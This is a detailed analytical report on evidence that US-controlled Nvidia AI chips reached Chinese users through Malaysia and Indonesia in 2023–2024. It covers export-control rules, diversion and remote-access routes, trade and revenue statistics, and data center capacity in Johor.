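# Chip diversion to China through data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia: the evidence from 2023 and 2024

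## Restricted chips and the ways Chinese companies get computing power abroad

Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US license to send the most powerful artificial intelligence chips to China, and officials review most applications with a presumption of denial. In 2023 and 2024, large numbers of the same chips went to Malaysia and Indonesia, where buyers normally needed no license. Journalists, researchers and US prosecutors have since linked some of those chips to Chinese companies. In some reported cases the servers went on to China, while in others they stayed in Southeast Asia and a Chinese company used them remotely.

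In export control, "diversion" means moving a controlled chip to a user or use that the rules do not allow, though people often use the word more broadly. Whether a particular chip was diverted depends on where it ended up, who owned it, and when it was sold, because the rules changed in the middle of the period.

### Accelerators, servers and clusters

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models by performing very large numbers of simple multiplications at once. Engineers first developed such processors for computer graphics, so they are also called GPUs (graphics processing units). The American company Nvidia dominated the market in 2023 and 2024 with its A100, its faster H100 and, from the end of 2024, its Blackwell chips. Most customers buy the chips in AI servers, computers that hold several accelerators, usually eight, along with ordinary processors,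 memory and fast connections between the chips. A cluster is a group of servers on one high-speed network that can work on a single job.

Large models need clusters because a single chip has too little memory to hold them and would take too long to train them. The biggest version of Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even an eight-chip server cannot hold the model at that precision. Time is the harder limit. According to Meta, training took about 31 million hours of H100 work, which is some 3,500 years for one chip or about eighty days for 16,000, roughly the number Meta used. A cluster of that size has 2,000 servers and draws about 20 megawatts. Running a finished model takes far fewer machines, but training a large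 one requires thousands of chips in one place and enough electricity to power them.

### One server and the parties that handle it

Nvidia designs its accelerators and has them made in Taiwan. It sells them mostly as boards of eight, called HGX, to server makers such as Dell or Supermicro, which build them into complete servers. Nvidia also sells complete systems, called DGX. Server makers sell to large customers directly or to resellers. In Southeast Asia, the next buyer is often a chip rental company, or neocloud, which buys accelerators, places them in data centers and rents out their computing power. Many of these companies own no buildings and lease space from a data center landlord, which provides the hall, electricity and cooling. The tenant, at the end of the chain, rents the computing power and may log in from another country.

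Each company in the chain knows its own customer but must take the rest largely on trust. Nvidia knows which server maker bought the boards and may have the name of the intended buyer. The server maker has a purchase order and a delivery address, and a reseller knows who paid. The rental company knows who signed for the computing power, but that customer may be an affiliate of the real user or may rent the capacity out again. The data center's landlord can measure how much electricity a hall uses but usually can't see what the machines are doing.

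The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department. Its October 2023 rule required exporters to print the control classification of restricted chips and servers on the commercial invoice, partly because companies abroad had asked for it (BIS, 2023). A Malaysian reseller can therefore see that the goods fall under US controls, but the invoice does not identify the eventual user. BIS was fairly relaxed about how far sellers must look into their customers. In its comments on a related control for supercomputers, it wrote that it expected sellers to weigh information they receive in the normal course of business and to look further where something seems wrong. It encouraged them to collect statements from end users but did not expect one from every computer user in China.

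### The rule of October 2022

The US government imposed the first restrictions by letter in late August 2022, when it notified Nvidia and AMD of new license requirements for certain chips bound for China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS implements new semiconductor and supercomputer-related export controls and end-use controls*. A general rule followed on October 7, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added two classes of goods to the US control list, 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Sending these items to China, or transferring them between parties inside China, now required a license. In January 2023 BIS extended the controls to Macau because of the risk that goods would be sent on from there, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

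The 2022 rule also covers reexports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, so a server that has lawfully reached Malaysia still needs a license before it can go on to China. This applies even to machines that have never been in the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Nvidia's chips from Taiwan are among those goods.

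The chip control also depended on the destination, so a Chinese company's office in Kuala Lumpur counted as a Malaysian address. The Entity List was an exception because it applies to particular organizations rather than countries. It is the US list of foreign organizations to which sellers may not send controlled goods without a license, which officials usually refuse. The 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organizations already on the list, at least nine of them because of work on supercomputers. BIS later explained that the license requirement applies when a listed organization is a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser, consignee or end user. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, Chinese internet companies with some of the greatest demand for AI chips, were not on the list in 2023 or 2024.

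### The rule of October 2023

The first rule restricted chips based on both their computing performance and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by lowering that speed and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, described the change as a clever tweak to the company's flagship processors.

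BIS closed this gap by changing what it measured. Since October 2023, the main criterion has been "total processing performance", essentially the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. An A800 computes as fast as an A100 and has the same score, so its slower connections no longer exempt it. A second test uses "performance density", the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 falls under the same control if its density is at least 5.92. The bureau added this test to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a few large ones. For a tier of less powerful chips, and for some powerful ones not meant for data centers,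 exporters could instead notify the bureau before shipping to China and wait 25 days for a possible objection.

Nvidia (2023) told US regulators in a filing that the new rule covered products including the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, as well as any system containing one of them, such as its DGX and HGX machines.

The rule also expanded the license requirement to cover more than forty countries and territories. A few weeks earlier, the government had already told Nvidia to seek licenses for sales of the A100 and H100 to some countries in the Middle East, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia's AI chips hit with new curbs for export*. The rule covered BIS's existing country groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargo), except for certain close partners. China belongs to all three groups. For destinations outside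 D:5 and Macau, BIS would normally approve an application unless the buyer had a parent company from D:5 or Macau.

Malaysia and Indonesia are in none of these groups. The country tables in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) place both in Group B, which covers most of the world. Their neighbors Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Burma are in Group D:1, so in 2024 an H100 server needed a license to go to Hanoi but not to Jakarta.

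The requirements were due to take effect on November 17, 2023, but the government applied them early to Nvidia's main data center chips. Nvidia disclosed on October 24 that they applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The company had been pushing to deliver some Chinese orders meant for 2024 before the November date, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2023).

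### The headquarters rule

A license requirement based only on the destination country does not stop a Chinese company from buying through a subsidiary in a country the requirement doesn't cover. BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies were already doing this, and that they were using and operating data centers abroad with controlled chips. It therefore also required sellers to get a license to supply the controlled chips and servers to any firm headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one, wherever the firm operates. The bureau wanted to keep such firms from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to train AI models. BIS would presume denial for these license applications too.

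The requirement for countries such as Malaysia applies when the seller has "knowledge" that the goods are for such a firm. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a seller cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately ignoring the facts. A seller who has checked in good faith and found nothing faces much less legal risk. The bureau was unsure how well sellers could apply the test, and in the same rule it asked for public comment on the definition of a headquartered company and on whether businesses could get the information needed to judge a foreign buyer's status.

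In January 2025 BIS issued a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies then asked whether the older headquarters requirement was still in force. Their questions prompted new guidance on May 31, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items*. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dated the requirement to November 17, 2023 and confirmed that it applies to Chinese-owned firms outside China. The guidance announced no new requirement, although Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) presented the guidance as the end of a legal route for Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia, and repeated one unnamed source's guess that they had bought hundreds of thousands of chips. The doubt arose only in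 2025, so the requirement's status was clear for sales in 2024.

The table shows how the rules applied to the sale of one H100 server to a buyer in Malaysia or Indonesia. It omits separate controls on weapons programs and military users.

| Buyer | License before November 17, 2023? | License from then to the end of 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Locally owned company, for its own use | No | No |
| Locally owned company that rents computing power to a Chinese tenant | Generally no | Generally no |
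| Local subsidiary of a company headquartered in China | Generally no | Yes |
| Organization on the Entity List | Yes | Yes |
| Any buyer, if the seller knows that the server is going on to China | Yes | Yes |

### Three routes to the same computing power

Physical diversion means shipping the chip itself on to China or Hong Kong without the required license. This was unlawful under US rules throughout 2023 and 2024 for the A100 and H100, but became unlawful for the A800 and H800 only with the second rule. Whether a 2023 shipment from Malaysia to China broke the chip controls can therefore depend on the model and the month. A company that sells a controlled item knowing that a violation is about to follow may also commit a violation. Evidence of diversion can include freight documents, a server missing from the data center where it should be, or a serial number that turns up in China. Because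 diversion is an offense, there may also be indictments and court records.

A company in China can buy servers through a front company that it owns or controls but that appears independent. The servers stay at the location declared in the paperwork. Before November 17, 2023, such a purchase generally needed no license as long as the chips stayed outside China and no listed organization took part. After that date, it needed one if the buyer's ultimate parent was Chinese. The rule is harder to apply when the Chinese company controls the buyer without owning it. A firm that is legally owned by a Singaporean or Malaysian citizen but depends on one Chinese customer for money and orders is not clearly headquartered in China, and the bureau's request for comments shows that it had not settled exactly which firms the definition covered. An inspector who counts the servers will find all of them, so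 evidence of Chinese control has to come from company registers, the directors' careers and the source of the money.

Remote access means using chips over a network, usually for rent, while they stay in a data center outside China. It was generally lawful in 2023 and 2024, and US officials knew of the gap. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned that Chinese users could move their work to rented computers in other countries. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate, and it asked cloud companies whether they could identify customers developing large AI models. No general license requirement for such rentals followed in 2023 or 2024. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS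 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

The gap exists because the controls apply to goods. A tenant who logs in from Hangzhou receives the results of a computation, and the chip does not change hands. If the rental company handed the servers over to the tenant's Malaysian subsidiary, the headquarters rule would cover it as a transfer within the country. Contracts that reserve a whole cluster for a single Chinese customer for several years come close to such a transfer, and when the bureau discussed cloud services in 2023, it did not specify where rental becomes a transfer. Remote access leaves evidence in contracts, payments and network logs, nearly all of which are privately held. Some tenants mention their overseas computing in company reports or to journalists, since they have done nothing unlawful.

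The routes can also overlap. A rental company with hidden Chinese owners may buy chips in breach of the headquarters rule and then rent them out in a way that is lawful in itself. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips in bulk for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, faces questions of this kind. The amount of evidence about a route is not a reliable guide to its size, because prosecutors collect evidence of smuggling but have no reason to investigate lawful rentals.

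Suppose that two identical H100 servers arrive in Johor, the Malaysian state opposite Singapore, in the spring of 2024. A locally owned rental company installs one and rents it to a company in China, an arrangement that requires no US license. The importer of the other sends it on to Shenzhen, which is an unlicensed reexport and possibly a crime. Both servers appear in Malaysian import statistics as the same kind of goods at about the same value. A third server, bought by a front company and still running in Johor, would appear the same way. Malaysian export statistics could distinguish the Shenzhen server from the other two if the shipper declared it correctly.

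## What trade and sales figures show

Taiwanese factories make Nvidia's chips and assemble many of the servers that hold them, so Taiwan's export records give an early indication of how much of this equipment went to Malaysia. The records show exports to Malaysia rising by several billion dollars in two years. These figures drew wide attention in April and May 2025, when users of X posted them and technology news sites reported on the posts. The records do not identify the buyers, and the customs categories are so broad that the share of AI servers is also uncertain.

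### The Taiwanese export figures

One set of numbers, described as GPU shipments, comes from an anonymous X user who cited official Taiwanese data. Nenni reproduced the post on an industry forum in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record* (2025). TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) both relied on the same post, so their agreement does not make the numbers more certain. The post does not identify which official table or HS code (the international customs number for a class of goods) the numbers come from.

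| Period | "GPU" shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $817 million | |
| 2023 | $1.276 billion | +56% |
| 2024 | $4.877 billion | +282% |
| January 2025 | $1.12 billion | |
| February 2025 | $627 million | |
| March 2025 | $1.96 billion | |
| April 2025 | $2.74 billion | |

The post's figure of "nearly 300%" for growth in 2024 is rounded up. Its four monthly figures for 2025 add up to its total of $6.45 billion, a third more than in all of 2024. The 3,400% in the headlines comes from comparing March and April 2025 with the same months of 2023, when Taiwan must have shipped only about $56 million and $78 million. The monthly average for early 2025 was about 300% higher than the monthly average for 2024.

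A second set of figures, from Taiwan's International Trade Administration, covers "computer systems" and parts. Lennart Heim, an AI hardware researcher, pointed out the figures on X before Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported them.

| Exports from Taiwan to Malaysia | March 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | $3.4 million | $401.92 million | $1,873.89 million |
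| Computer parts | $27.04 million | $15 million | $60.83 million |

The quoted rise of 366% from March 2024 to March 2025 is correct. The article also gave a rise of 55,117% since March 2023, which differs from the 55,014% calculated from the rounded figures only because of rounding. A percentage this large mostly reflects how small the trade was in March 2023.

Other published numbers do not match either set. TrendForce put exports of computer systems at $2.401 billion in March 2025 and $161.18 million a year earlier. Its article appeared on May 12, when the April figures were new, so it may have printed April's numbers under the wrong month. Fudzilla (2025) reported that Malaysia had imported $3.4 billion in processors from Taiwan in two months, more than in all of 2024. That comparison is wrong if the 2024 total was $4.877 billion, unless the site counted a narrower class of goods.

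All of these accounts concern Malaysia, and none includes a matching series for Indonesia. Any estimate of how much equipment went to Indonesia therefore has to rely on other kinds of evidence.

### What the customs codes cover

International customs codes use four digits for a heading and six for a narrower class within it. Heading 8471 covers computers and the units that make them up, with laptops in 8471.30, disk drives in 8471.70, and units not classified elsewhere in 8471.80. Heading 8473 covers parts. Nvidia classifies its DGX and HGX systems under 8471.50 and its separate accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware. According to the same article, Taiwan's database gives totals only for whole headings, which would put cheap laptops and AI servers in one figure.

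That explanation is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Trade of $3.4 million in a month between two electronics producers is very little for a heading that includes every laptop and disk drive. Heim's post referred to "HS84718", which is narrower than the heading, so the computer systems series may cover only the leftover class of units. If so, it leaves out laptops and follows AI hardware more closely than the article suggested, but it also misses any server that an exporter files under 8471.50, as Nvidia does with its own servers.

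The label "GPU shipments" is also misleading. In March 2025 that series was $1.96 billion, while exports under the parts heading, where single accelerators belong, were only $61 million. Most of the $1.96 billion must therefore be equipment that exporters declared as computers or computer units. Computer systems and parts together came to $1.93 billion that month, close to the "GPU" figure, although in March 2023 their sum was well below it. A complete server costs much more than its accelerators alone, so dividing the total by the price of a bare chip would greatly overstate the number of chips.

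Shipment records can avoid this problem when they name the product, but C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, could count only the chips its documents explicitly mentioned.

### A worldwide rise in server sales

Exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose sharply in December 2023, as Tom's Hardware noted, soon after the second US chip rule. The timing fits the suspicion that Chinese buyers moved their orders to Malaysia. However, the same rule introduced the license requirement for Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad, which made it harder for them to buy in Malaysia.

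Taiwan's server exports were also rising almost everywhere. In June 2024 its exports of information, communication and audiovisual products to all markets reached $10.7 billion, 114% more than a year earlier, according to Digitimes. Its exports of data processing units to the US averaged $840 million a month in the first seven months of 2023 and reached $6.1 billion in July 2024, according to Voronoi's *Taiwan's AI-Driven Exports to US Match China and Hong Kong* (2024). That one month exceeds Malaysia's "GPU" total for the year. Exports to the US also grew about sevenfold, while Malaysia's annual total grew about fourfold. The product classes may differ, but Malaysia's growth in 2024 was not unusual enough to need a special explanation. The amount of equipment it received does need one, because Malaysia has few AI companies of its own.

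### Data centers, assembly plants and stockpiles

The simplest explanation is that the servers went into new data centers. Investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and ByteDance had put more than $25 billion into the region in about eighteen months, according to Tom's Hardware's 2025 article *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*.

Malaysia's statistics give this explanation some support. In December 2024 its imports of capital goods, the machines and equipment that businesses use, rose 41.5% from a year earlier to 17.4 billion ringgit, or about $3.9 billion, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2024* (2025). Imports of parts and accessories for such equipment rose 15.8%. One would expect this growth in imports of finished machines if companies were fitting out data centers. But the statistics sort goods by type,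 so a server that was later shipped on to China could also count as a capital good.

The data vendor TradeInt put Malaysia's imports under heading 8471 at $17.64 billion in 2025 and listed a local ByteDance unit among the country's largest importers, with $5.09 billion in goods. If correct, this would support the data center explanation and point to a Chinese user. But the ranking is inconsistent, because it places that unit above a company with $5.18 billion. A company's import total also doesn't show whether the goods were controlled accelerators, older chips or ordinary equipment.

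Malaysia also builds servers for other countries. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and Supermicro began shipping from Malaysia at the end of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025). Assembly could still be a major cause even though Taiwan's exports of computer parts are small. Nvidia classifies its HGX boards, which a factory installs in a server, as computers under 8471.50, so the parts heading may not include the most valuable component.

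American import data show a similar pattern. US imports of goods labeled as GPUs grew 70% in 2024 to $54.3 billion, according to *Dynamics in US GPU Market driven by Rapid Advancement of AI*, a collection of charts. Imports from Malaysia apparently grew 176%, the fastest of any supplier listed, compared with 81% for Taiwan and 46% for Indonesia. The growth rate alone does not show how large the trade was, and "GPU" could again cover whole computers.

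Malaysian exports to the US kept rising in 2025, growing 51% in the year to March, according to WTO Center's *Malaysia's exports up in March ahead of US tariffs*. In December 2025, exports of electrical and electronic products to the US were 8.6 billion ringgit, or 73%, higher than a year before, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026). These products include many goods besides servers, and some American buyers rushed to beat new tariffs in early 2025. Still, assembly for the American market probably accounts for a growing part of the later shipments. It explains less of the rise in early 2024, before Supermicro's plant was shipping.

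Stockpiling is a plausible cause only for the later figures. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was due to take effect on May 15. Heim suggested in April that companies might be stockpiling before that deadline, or that the chips might be processed in Malaysia and then shipped elsewhere. Stockpiling would fit the jump from $627 million in February to $2.74 billion in April. It cannot explain why shipments nearly quadrupled in 2024, before companies knew what the rule would require. The wider electronics boom also continued after the deadline. EconoTimes' *Malaysia Sets Record RM41.8 Billion Trade Surplus Amid U.S. Chip Risks* (2026) reports that Malaysia's monthly trade passed 400 billion ringgit for the first time in October 2026 as electronics exports surged.

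### Differences between Taiwan's and Malaysia's records

If the Taiwanese shipments entered Malaysia in the ordinary way, Malaysian import statistics should show them. The published totals for 2024 as a whole are too broad to test this. The "GPU" series rose by $3.6 billion that year, or about 16 billion ringgit, while Malaysia's imports of all goods rose by 159 billion ringgit.

The $1.96 billion that Taiwan reportedly shipped in March 2025 equals about 8.7 billion ringgit. Yet Malaysia's total imports fell 2.8% from a year earlier to 112.6 billion ringgit, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia, and its imports of capital goods fell 19.2%, according to WTO Center. Since Malaysia imports roughly 15 to 17 billion ringgit of capital goods in a typical December, several billion ringgit of additional servers should have been noticeable in the figures. Either other purchases dropped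 sharply, or much of the equipment entered the statistics later, in another class, or not at all.

In April, by contrast, imports of electrical and electronic products were 21.5 billion ringgit higher than a year before, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia. Some of March's shipments may therefore have been recorded late. Imports from Taiwan were up by 6.8 billion ringgit, or about $1.5 billion. The Taiwanese "GPU" series was $2.3 billion above its 2024 monthly average.

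The difference could have several ordinary causes. Imports of other Taiwanese goods may have fallen. Customs services usually credit imports to the country of origin, so a server assembled in the United States and shipped through Taiwan can count as American, and Malaysia's imports from the US rose by 9.7 billion ringgit that month. Trade statistics also generally exclude goods that only pass through a country in transit, so a cargo transshipped through Malaysia (sent through it on the way to another country) could appear in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia but not in Malaysia's imports.

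### Recorded exports to China and Hong Kong

Malaysia's published export totals show little sign of a new server trade with China. Exports to China rose 9.6% in December 2024, which the Department of Statistics Malaysia attributed to petroleum products and palm oil. They fell in February 2025 and fell 1.3% in March. Malaysia's re-exports of all goods (total exports minus those of domestic origin) fell about 7% in 2024, to 293 billion ringgit, although they rose by a third in December.

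Exports to Singapore and Hong Kong grew more. Electronics exports to Singapore doubled in December 2024, an increase of 6.2 billion ringgit. In March 2025 total exports to Hong Kong rose by 1.9 billion ringgit, or about 26%. Both cities are trading hubs from which goods can travel on to China, but they also handle large volumes of ordinary electronics, and these totals do not separate AI servers from products such as memory chips.

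Chinese import records offer a better check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz, a researcher at Epoch AI, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports, a gap of $3.2 billion. Physical diversion would produce such a gap, because a smuggler has a reason to hide a controlled server from Malaysian or American officials. The importer has less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, because Chinese law does not enforce the US controls.

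Misdeclared cargo can explain how exports disappear from the Malaysian figures. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). An official said that the papers listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions. In October officers stopped another shipment, falsely described as "electric components", according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The authorities have said only that its destination was in Asia. Both seizures came after Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement in July 2025, so exporters may have declared such goods differently in 2024.

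A gap between two countries' records can also have innocent causes. China records imports by country of origin, while an exporting country may know only the next destination. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a Hong Kong dealer who lawfully resells it to China, Malaysia can record an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia. The class also includes ordinary servers that need no US license. The origin rule can also hide smuggling, because China should record a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, unless the importer declares otherwise.

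The $3.2 billion gap may include lawful trade, and it misses servers that Chinese customs recorded under another origin or did not record at all, so it is not a measure of smuggled chips. It also combines 2024 and 2025. Even so, it is the strongest sign of physical diversion in the trade figures, because data center construction in Malaysia would not make Chinese customs record extra imports. If the entire gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would equal less than a third of Taiwan's reported "GPU" shipments for 2024 and the first four months of 2025, which came to $11.3 billion. The share would be smaller over the full two years, because Taiwan kept shipping for the rest of 2025.

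A manufacturer's records can show which customer bought a particular server, which trade statistics cannot. In November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte checked the serial numbers of AI servers reportedly found in Shanghai against its own records and traced them to a Malaysian customer, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte had shipped the servers in late 2025, so the case does not establish what happened in 2023 or 2024. The same month, the Malaysian government said it would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

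### Nvidia's revenue from Singapore

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 8.5% in fiscal 2024 to 18.14% in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Singapore has little room or electricity for new data centers, so many people suspected that the chips were being sent on to China.

The first of these percentages belongs to a different year. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, gives the following amounts:

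| Fiscal year (ends in January) | Revenue billed to Singapore | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.3 billion | $27.0 billion | 8.5% |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $60.9 billion | 11.2% |
| 2025 | $23.7 billion | $130.5 billion | 18.1% |

The figures are based on where Nvidia sent its invoices. If a company's purchasing office is in Singapore, Nvidia reports the sale under Singapore, even if a Taiwanese factory builds the servers and the company receives them in Texas. In the same annual report, Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing and almost always have the products shipped elsewhere. It put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of total revenue, or less than $2.6 billion. At least $21 billion of the Singapore revenue therefore came from goods shipped elsewhere.

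Nvidia also replied that most of the sales involved shipments to places other than China. In August 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that US-based customers accounted for more than 99% of the data center computing revenue billed to Singapore in the latest quarter. If that is accurate, there is little reason to treat the Singapore total as a measure of Chinese demand. But the figure doesn't show where the chips ended up or who used them, since an American company can install them in Malaysia. It also covers a quarter after the period studied here.

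The same accounting makes Malaysia hard to find in Nvidia's reports. Nvidia had sorted its revenue by billing location since well before the export controls, though the X post behind the "GPU" series accused it of inventing a new method to avoid naming the country. Shipments to Malaysia equaled 12.4% of Nvidia's expected revenue of $43 billion for February to April 2025, slightly less than the 13% the post calculated. This percentage is not Malaysia's share of Nvidia's sales, because the Taiwanese figure includes what server makers add to Nvidia's boards and any equipment that contains no Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's revenue includes only what its own customers pay it.

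### From dollars to chips and megawatts

Converting the $4.877 billion for 2024 into a number of servers gives a rough test of whether Malaysia had room for the equipment. Assuming that all of the money paid for AI servers with eight accelerators each gives an upper limit, since the series probably includes other goods.

The two Malaysian seizures give prices for whole servers. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that officials valued 30 servers at about $12.1 million in October 2026, or roughly $403,000 each. The 72 servers from June were worth 16.71 million Singapore dollars (about US$13 million), or roughly $180,000 each. Neither value comes from 2024, and officials have not named the chips in the October shipment, so the prices give only a plausible range. The electricity calculation uses 1.25 kilowatts per accelerator, the rate at which a cluster of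 16,000 draws 20 megawatts.

| | At the higher price | At the lower price |
|---|---|---|
| Price per server | $403,000 | $180,000 |
| Price per accelerator, server included | $50,400 | $22,500 |
| Accelerators for $4.877 billion | 97,000 | 217,000 |
| Electricity needed | 121 megawatts | 271 megawatts |

Excluding ordinary computer trade would lower these numbers. If the $817 million shipped in 2022 was all ordinary equipment and that trade continued unchanged, about $4.06 billion of the 2024 shipments would be left for AI servers. That would buy between 81,000 and 180,000 accelerators, which need roughly 100 to 225 megawatts. Counting servers that reached Malaysia from countries other than Taiwan would raise the total.

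The property consultancy JLL estimated that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together had nearly 2,000 megawatts of data center capacity, according to breached.company's *The Digital Silk Road in Suitcases*. The estimate gives no separate figure for Malaysia. Singapore's government put its own country's capacity at more than 1,400 megawatts in 2024, which would leave about 600 for the other three if the two counts are comparable. They may not be, because property consultants often leave out data centers that companies build for themselves. Based on these figures, the servers shipped in 2024 would have needed a large part of the capacity outside Singapore, some of which older equipment already occupied. However, new data halls were opening quickly, and servers can be stored until power is available.

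The result of 100 to 270 megawatts is compatible with all of the equipment being in Malaysia, whereas 2,000 megawatts would have meant that much of it could not have been running there. But the result does not rule out substantial diversion. At the same prices, the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records equals 63,000 to 142,000 accelerators, which would draw about 80 to 180 megawatts. The uncertainty in the 2024 estimate is about as large, so many servers could have left for China without making the remaining total look implausible. The comparison also cannot detect remote access, since a server in Johor needs the same electricity whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

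## Chinese cloud companies and data center construction in Malaysia and Indonesia

At the start of 2023, Malaysia's data centers could have powered only part of the equipment that Taiwan shipped there over the next two years. By early 2025 they had capacity for much more, mainly because of new buildings in Johor. Chinese companies were among the first large customers of Johor's data centers, and in early 2024 two landlords with ties to China ran almost all of the state's working data center capacity. Property consultants, the national power company and the landlords have documented this growth fairly well, including the buildings, their owners and some tenants, but they have rarely documented the chips inside.

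### Capacity in Malaysia

The industry uses megawatts to measure several different quantities. Live capacity is the power that finished data halls can deliver to computers. Load is the power that the sites draw. The pipeline is the capacity that developers are building or planning, some of which never gets built. Johor rejected nearly 30% of data center applications between June and December 2024, according to *Malaysia Crowned SE Asia’s Top Data Centre Hub* (Caillavet, 2024).

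Many published figures combine planned capacity with live capacity. The Jakarta Post's *Byte-sized potential* reports that Johor grew from 10 megawatts to 1.3 gigawatts between 2019 and 2022, but most of that total must be planned capacity. *Data Centre Research Report* (2023), a survey by the property consultancy Knight Frank, lists 712 megawatts in Johor in early 2023, of which only 14 were live.

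| | Early 2023 | Late 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live capacity, Johor | 14 MW | nearly 400 MW | 1,110 MW (July 2026) |
| Live capacity, all of Malaysia | about 100 MW | 505 MW | 1,025 MW (end of 2025) |
| Load, Malaysian data centers | | 248 MW (September) | 1,054 MW (March 2026) |

The later Johor figures come from the market research firm DC Byte (2025) and from a Knight Frank survey summarized in The Edge Malaysia's *Johor leads Asia-Pacific data centre pipeline* (2026). For Malaysia as a whole, TechNode Global reports Knight Frank's count of 54 working data centers at the end of 2024, and NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026) gives an estimate by the consultancy JLL. The surveys use different methods, so small differences between them mean little. Knight Frank's 2023 report is also internally inconsistent, with a table that lists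 19 live megawatts at one Johor site, more than the report's total for the state.

Kuala Lumpur and its surroundings had 86 megawatts of live data center capacity in early 2023. At the end of 2024, all of Malaysia outside Johor had about 105 megawatts (the national total minus Johor's), so nearly all of the growth took place in Johor. Kuala Lumpur is only now catching up, with about 600 megawatts under construction by JLL's estimate.

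Electricity use is another check on whether the imported servers were running in Malaysia. By September 2024 the national power company, TNB, had built connections for 1,700 megawatts of data centers, but they drew only 248 megawatts, according to The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024). At the upper end of the earlier estimate, the servers shipped from Taiwan in 2024 alone would need about 270 megawatts. Either that estimate is too high, or many servers were still waiting for data center space, or some had left the country.

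TNB's managers expected the load to reach 60% to 70% of the connected capacity by the end of the year, which would have been more than 1,000 megawatts. In March 2025 it was only 485 megawatts, according to figures in Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand* (2026), though it had nearly doubled in six months, rising by 237 megawatts. This is consistent with many servers having arrived some months before their owners could switch them on, but does not prove it, because the load also includes ordinary computers and probably the cooling.

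### Building, renting space and renting chips

A company that builds its own data center buys land, arranges the electricity and decides who may enter. Microsoft took this approach in Johor, where it bought a site for $85 million in June 2024. Building gives a company the most control, but it takes the most money and time.

A company that rents data center space brings its own servers, and the landlord provides the building, power and cooling. The company can usually keep its hall locked, and it decides when to replace or remove a machine. Landlords often build an entire facility to one customer's requirements. This type of facility made up 96% of Johor's live capacity in early 2024, according to DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024).

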